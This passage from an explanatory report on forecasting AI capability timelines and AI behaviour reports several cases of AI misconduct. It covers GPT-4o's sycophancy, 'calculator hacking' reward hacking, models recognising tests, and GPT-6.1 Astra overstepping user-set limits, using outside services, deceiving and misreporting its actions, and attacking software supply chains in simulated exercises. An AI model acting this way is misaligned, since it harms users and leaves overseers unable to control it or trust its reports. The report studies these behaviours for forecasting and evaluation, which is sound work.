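The shape of the trend still makes a large difference to his forecast. In his version of the model, AI fully automates coding in 2029 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and in 2034 if they grow exponentially at the long-run rate. If they grow exponentially at the recent rate, doubling every four months, the date is 2030. Replacing the long-run rate with the recent one therefore moves the date by four years, almost as much as the five years from changing the shape.

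The main objection to the AI Futures model is that it relies heavily on its authors' guesses. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the authors, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in their earlier model to December 2031 in this one. They attribute about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI assistance, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. They attribute one year each to modelling the computing power that experiments need, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and updated parameters. Improvements to the model changed the authors' views more than new data did.

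### When the curves would separate

An example shows how long the three shapes take to become distinguishable. Each column below starts with a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, which doubles every four months at first. The first levels off at 400 hours and the second keeps doubling every four months. In the third, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months later | Levelling off | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
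|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 104 hours | 113 hours | 117 hours |
| 12 | 211 hours | 320 hours | 418 hours |
| 24 | 367 hours | 2,560 hours | 16,600 hours |

After a year, the neighbouring columns differ by factors of 1.5 and 1.3, less than METR's typical error of a factor of two. The levelling curve falls to half the exponential after about 15 months, in December 2027, and the fastest curve reaches twice the exponential after about 17 months, in February 2028. The curves would separate sooner if the ceiling were lower or if each doubling shortened the next by more. In the third column, all the remaining doublings together take 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2030.

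METR may be unable to detect the difference between exponential and faster growth when it appears. The exponential trend reaches about 540 hours by December 2027, and one human attempt at a task of that length would cost METR at least $27,000. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have to give up measuring time horizons by 2027, which would leave no way to tell whether they were still growing exponentially or heading toward infinity. METR's November 2026 update, which has much longer tasks, postponed this problem but did not solve it.

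The AI Futures Project has since looked for measures that depend less on the shape of the curve. In August 2026, it gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when coding is automated. Coding counts as automated when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. On these estimates, the uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated in about May 2028.

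The forecast date is less sensitive to an error in the current uplift than to one in the doubling time. If the current uplift is only 1.2, the upper end of the range that METR found in a study of programmers, the date is a year later. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the date is 21 months later. The five-month estimate rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

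The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and was surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is less reassuring because the same three people chose the parameters for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, though Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

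### Epoch's forecast for October 2028

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues made a three-year forecast without modelling causes. They projected that the frontier on their capability scale would rise by 0.55 units a year, from GPT-5's 2.65 to about 4.4 in October 2028. They converted this score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These can't be working weeks. Both ends of the interval match the paper's conversion formula only if a week has 168 hours:

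time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The central forecast is about 2,900 hours, or 17 months of human work at about 167 hours a month, with an interval from under three months to 30 months. This is fairly close to the 2,060 hours that METR's fast trend gave for November 2028 when it gradually slowed towards the slow trend.

The interval covers uncertainty in the slope but not the chance that the slope changes. Ho and colleagues mention that a slowdown in computing power or AI's contribution to research could change it, and it may have changed once before in their data. A line with one bend, fitted to those data, rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. However, on simulated data with no speed-up, the same method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Starting from GPT-5's score, the earlier slope gives about 150 hours in October 2028, less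 than one month of work, while the later slope gives 6,200 hours, or about three years. Astra has reportedly reached 40 hours already, so the earlier slope looks far too low.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. A straight line through the data available then would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. The small error is encouraging because they chose the hardest date for their method, but the backtest covers a lead time of only one year. If growth had continued at 0.689 units a year for three years, a forecast based on 0.352 would be one unit too low, and the forecast of the time horizon would be too low by a factor of about 40.

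### What past long-range forecasts can show

A proper test of ten-year forecasts needs forecasts that are at least ten years old. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts at long-range forecasting and concluded that they reveal little about how accurate long-range forecasts can be. Most of the forecasts were too vague to score and lacked probabilities. It was also hard to tell whether the questions were as difficult as the ones people care about today.

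Old forecasts about AI have the same problem. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, but Moravec's first date was wrong and the later dates haven't arrived yet. People also remember these forecasts partly because they now look plausible, and forget others from the same period.

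Newer forecasts of the same type underestimated their inputs. Tom Davidson's model from the early 2020s predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. An advantage of modelling causes is that a forecaster can check the inputs years before the result arrives.

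The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, allows similar checks because it gives specific predictions for each stage. In August 2026 the group estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, the 16 months since publication would have brought about 12 months of the scenario's progress. The predictions about the automation of coding in early 2026 were close, as was the prediction that the best American models would be about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario. In one survey, public concern about AI had not risen as predicted.

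This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, though the authors graded their own work and the overall pace depends on which measures they include. They also dropped the oldest predictions from the latest comparison. Most importantly, the test covers less than a year and a half, and the scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after AI takes over research.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so the timeline was never a forecast that all the authors shared.

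### Why the dates for general AI moved

The predicted arrival dates for general AI have shifted by much more time than passed between the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, collects several of these changes. The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

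| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | about 2070 (made in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
| AI Impacts survey, machines better at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts survey, all jobs automatable | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Kokotajlo, automated coding | late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |

The rows are not comparable because their definitions differ. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, needs a definition it can check, so its definition is easier to meet than most. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers predicted that the automation of all jobs would come 69 years after machines that do every task better than people, although the two sound similar.

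Most changes in the forecasts followed news. Between the two AI Impacts surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved by 13 years. Training compute had been growing quickly for more than a decade, so a forecaster who had extended that trend would have had little reason to change the date that much. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly after a major release. In 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved by more than a year in three months, partly because METR had changed its set of tasks and his group adopted the new results.

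Forecasters can reasonably react to news, since new models are real evidence. But Metaculus's median fell by 37 years in about six years, or roughly six years for every year that passed. If forecasters use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they kept underestimating a trend that was already visible, but doesn't prove it, because the models may have been surprising several times in a row.

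The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later at the end of 2025, mainly because of changes to the model, and earlier in April and August 2026. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the group's old most likely date with its new median, as *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. The most likely date is usually earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

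Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Government limits or voluntary pauses would delay the real dates without showing that the model was wrong. As of 24 November, the group had not published a newer timelines forecast.

### Whether accuracy at one year carries over to ten

Metaculus's forecasters have a good record on resolved questions, most of which had short lead times. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over to general AI. They cite a tournament in which superforecasters, who have a good record over shorter periods, still disagreed substantially with experts about the risks of AI after months of discussion. In a 2025 panel by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040,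 while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

All three curves in the example above would pass a one-year test, given METR's usual measurement error, but two years later they would differ by factors of thousands. A good one-year record therefore shows that a forecaster understands the present, but it is little help in choosing between theories about what happens later.

Political forecasts provide some of the only direct evidence on accuracy several years ahead. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run. So short-term skill may carry over to longer forecasts to some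 extent within a subject, but both of these subjects change more slowly than AI.

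## Forecasting what AI systems tend to do

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI capabilities will grow over the next few years, but few expect them to shrink. It is less clear whether a system's propensities, meaning how often it does something in given conditions, will rise or fall. A model tends to behave much the same from week to week if nobody changes it and people use it for the same things. But an update from its developer can make a behaviour several times more or less common within a day.

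### What clean tests rule out

Take a model that is already in use. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, so the evidence would be compatible with up to about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses would require 30 million clean tests.

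The rule works only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other, which they often aren't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests for self-interested behaviour with 30 questions, each in six wordings. If a model gave 180 good answers, the rule would put the failure rate below 1.7%. But if all six wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%. Kaplan therefore treats each question, not each wording, as an independent test.

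Ruling out failures that nobody has thought of takes more data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. Misbehaviour that occurs once in 35,000 responses would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only about one sample in 200. The audit found nothing new, so any new kind was probably rarer than one in 35,000. This bound is almost seven times as high as 3/n, because the audit might miss a kind that occurred only once or twice.

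### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can rarely run millions of tests, but they can get more information from each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one once in 1,000 tries. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the chance of a particular answer directly from the model's word probabilities. This gives the tester a small probability of harm for each query, even if every query got a safe answer when first tested.

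Most of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries rises. They convert each probability p into a score and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

score = −ln(−ln p)

score that one query in n exceeds = a + b × ln n

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts a line like this for many distributions. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the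 worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. Some misses were enormous, and the average error was a factor of about 50, but most of the large misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average error in percentage points was below two. The method underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%.

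They also tested whether different system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points for questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast.

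The main weakness is that the line depends on only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while popular services handle billions. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the method can forecast only the effect of more queries of the same kind. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

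### Drift in a model that stays in service

The way people use a model changes even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues measured how much the rate of each misbehaviour varied from week to week while a single version was in service, and compared this with the change at the next release. For the median category, the variation within a version was larger, but the largest changes came with new releases. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts and other settings while the models were in service, so users weren't responsible for all of the weekly variation.

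This affects how much of the record to keep. Williams and colleagues sampled past conversations from a long window to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal patterns. They later suspected that the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts. When they replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Conversations from two years earlier were still useful, but clearly worse than recent ones.

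Before explaining a change in a failure rate, a forecaster should check that it isn't noise. Kaplan gives the example of a rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 independent tests before and after, the failures rise from four to nine, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. The same rise in the rate would reach two standard errors with about 2,000 tests each time. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and reporting how large a change the test could have missed.

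### What updates can change

An update can quickly make a persistence forecast wrong. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When the models classified 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or composite, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. In another arithmetic task, 68% of GPT-4's answers changed. Kaplan notes that the same study found that answers from the same version varied only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so noise can't explain a change this large.

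In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Models acquire their capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Developers do regularly repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that shapes how a model uses those capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to the first version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers. They added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite".

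The revised study supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored 51% on a test of half primes and half composites but only about 2% on primes alone. Testing only primes therefore made the decline look much larger. The March version did better on composites in the revised study than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because their test excluded numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise as composite.

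Much of the remaining decline occurred because GPT-4 stopped reasoning step by step when asked to. In March, the request raised its accuracy by 24 points. In June, its average answer to the same request was four characters long, down from 638. A forecast of little change between March and June would have been right about GPT-4's abilities but wrong about its behaviour, and the change still caused problems for businesses whose software relied on the old behaviour.

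OpenAI had better data and still missed that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model was flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

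The standard test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. There was no series of earlier measurements to extrapolate, and testing the changes separately couldn't have shown how they would interact. The problem became clear within two days of real use.

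*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a forecaster can tell, before fine-tuning, if a dataset will make a model misbehave broadly. Filtering data with these forecasts often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear when models answered freely. The method isn't yet reliable enough to guide training.

AI systems are harder to forecast because their behaviour doesn't always change in proportion to their training data. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until the harmful share rose from 75% to 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models became steadily worse as the share increased. A forecast based on stable past behaviour can therefore miss a sudden change after more training, or when a business turns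 off reasoning to save money.

### Four versions of GPT-5

OpenAI has published the most useful data for forecasting what the next model in a series will tend to do. Williams and colleagues measured how often four versions of GPT-5 produced disallowed content in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
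|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |

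Six of the nine categories reversed direction at least once. A forecaster extrapolating from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would have expected hate to more than triple again, but it fell by half. The last three categories moved in the same direction at every update, but if rises and falls were equally likely, two of the nine would be expected to do so by chance.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict these rates by simulating the next release. They took real conversations with the previous model, deleted its last response and had the new model write a replacement. They then counted how often the replacements broke the rules. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses the method alongside its other safety checks.

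The next table compares five forecasts for GPT-5.4 across the nine categories. The simulated rates are theirs, and the other forecasts follow from the published figures. A forecast's typical error is the geometric mean of the factors by which it missed.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Continue the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | factor of 2.2 |
| Average of the three earlier versions | factor of 1.8 |
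| GPT-5.2's rate (persistence) | factor of 1.6 |
| Simulated rate | factor of 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2's rate × simulated change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | factor of 1.4 |

Trend extrapolation did worst and lost to persistence in seven of the nine categories. Using more history didn't help either, since the average of three versions did worse than the latest one alone. The ranking of the forecasts doesn't change if the extremism category, where the numbers are tiny, is excluded. The last forecast probably did well because the simulation was consistently biased in some categories, and this bias cancels out when two simulated models are compared. But that forecast was calculated after the results were known, on nine categories and one release, so it needs testing on later models.

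OpenAI's comparison covered 20 categories, including misaligned actions such as deceiving users about tools. Simulation was more accurate than persistence in only 11 of them and was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change, although a large simulated change is a good hint. The researchers had revised the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the real rates.

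The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and simulation would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the system they used to generate responses, which differed from the one behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

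### Why published test scores can mislead

Outsiders usually see only the test results that developers publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's cards include scores on challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether changes in these scores matched changes in real use. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores gave the right direction in 7 and simulation in 12.

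Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where the test found no failures in any version. In the other three, the test got the direction of change wrong. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, failures on the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the real rate rose by two-thirds. Difficult prompts can still show how a model responds to an attack, but they are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

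Even these scores aren't always comparable from one system card to the next. OpenAI had changed the AI graders that mark the answers since it published GPT-5's card, so Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's scores. Otherwise, differences between the scores would have reflected changes in the grading as well as changes in the models.

Averaging many behaviours into one safety score can also hide changes in individual behaviours. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan found clear changes in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight, but the overall score for seven behaviours didn't change. The type of task also matters. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A falling rate of misbehaviour in chat tests is therefore weak evidence that agents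 are misbehaving less.

METR's time horizons also can't show how much more often newer models cheat, because cheating changes the estimates more for the strongest models, which are near the test's ceiling.

### Does awareness of tests grow with size?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. If the ability to recognise tests grew predictably with model size, forecasters could estimate it for models that don't exist yet. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) claims that it does. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the signal the probes detected grew with model size along a power law.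 The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the pattern, because those models might have seen the benchmarks during training.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2, and found no signs that the models had memorised the benchmark. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The last column shows how often the model correctly said whether a prompt was a test when asked directly, where guessing would give 50%.

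| Model | Parameters in billions | Probe score | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

Neither model family improves steadily with size. A line through the probe scores of the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts a score of 0.90 at 32 billion, but the actual score was 0.73. In Gemma 2, both measures fell as the models grew. The probe score is also a poor guide to behaviour, since the Qwen models with the highest scores did no better than guessing when asked.

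Manek's results are good evidence that no single law holds for all models, but they don't show that larger models are generally less aware. The two studies used different generations of Gemma, and all of the models are small or old by 2026 standards. Commercial models also differ in training as well as size.

How often a model shows a behavior can depend more on the choice of test than on the model. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests, in 26.8% of cases in another, and in 0.018% of real conversations. If a developer replaced the first group of tests with the second, the measured rate would rise more than twentyfold even if the model stayed the same.

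High awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily make the results wrong. Kaplan cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not their output described the situation as a test. But Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A forecaster who sees misbehaviour fall while awareness rises can't tell whether the model has improved or has only become better at detecting tests.

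### When the newer model does worse

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

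The two changes may be connected. GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles without overstepping its permissions. If she is right, training for persistence could both raise capability and worsen behaviour. OpenAI hadn't established the cause when it announced the decision but planned to investigate.

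Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest the problem had been growing. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, AISI measured how often OpenAI's models carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain, meaning software that other programs depend on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 0% for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

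These three points can't support much of a forecast, even though they look like a trend. AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, and a model with a true rate of 6.3% would show no attacks in 40 independent runs about 7% of the time. Extending the last change in a straight line gives 52% for the next model, while repeating the last growth factor gives an impossible 135%.

The figures also combine propensity with capability, because they count only completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If the first succeeded in 21% of its attempts and the second in 97%, their rates would be 6.3% and 29.1%, although their propensity to attack was the same. Counting attempts and successes separately would show whether propensity or capability had changed. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the models may have recognised the simulation.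 The increase is still worrying, because a propensity that did little harm in a weaker model can become dangerous in a more capable one.

Other measures have hardly changed. In Anthropic's automated test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 showed about as much misaligned behaviour as Claude Opus 4.8. No single trend describes how AI systems tend to behave, because recent models have become worse on some measures, stayed level on others and moved back and forth on many.

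### Which records help at each lead time

The most useful record for forecasting a system's behaviour over the next few weeks is the latest usage log for the same version. A developer can forecast common failures from their recent rate and use Jones and colleagues' method for failures too rare to appear in the log. Outsiders have to run their own tests repeatedly, and a model can change while keeping the same name. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

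The previous version's rate of a behavior is the best simple starting point for forecasting the next version's rate. Once a candidate model exists, simulation can show which rates are likely to change. Until then, a forecaster has little reason to assume the last change will continue, and should widen the forecast range if the developer is changing its training rewards or giving the model new tools.

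For a forecast several versions ahead, the history of the whole model line is useful mainly for showing how much rates tend to vary. In the GPT-5 table, the median change was a factor of 1.5 after one update, 1.5 after two and 2.2 after three. Eight of the 27 single-update changes were a factor of two or more. These figures give a rough range for a forecast a few updates ahead, but they come from one company over seven months, and the rates in different categories often rose or fell together.

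When a model is several years away, forecasters have no candidate to simulate and no training data to examine. Past rates also come mostly from chat, while future systems may spend much of their time acting as agents. Forecasters should therefore state their assumptions about training, tools and safeguards, and allow for rates many times higher or lower than past ones.

It should also specify whether it covers all the models a company builds or only those it releases. A record of released models would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra and make OpenAI's newest models look better behaved than they are. That record is suitable for forecasting what the public will encounter, but it would understate the risks inside the company.
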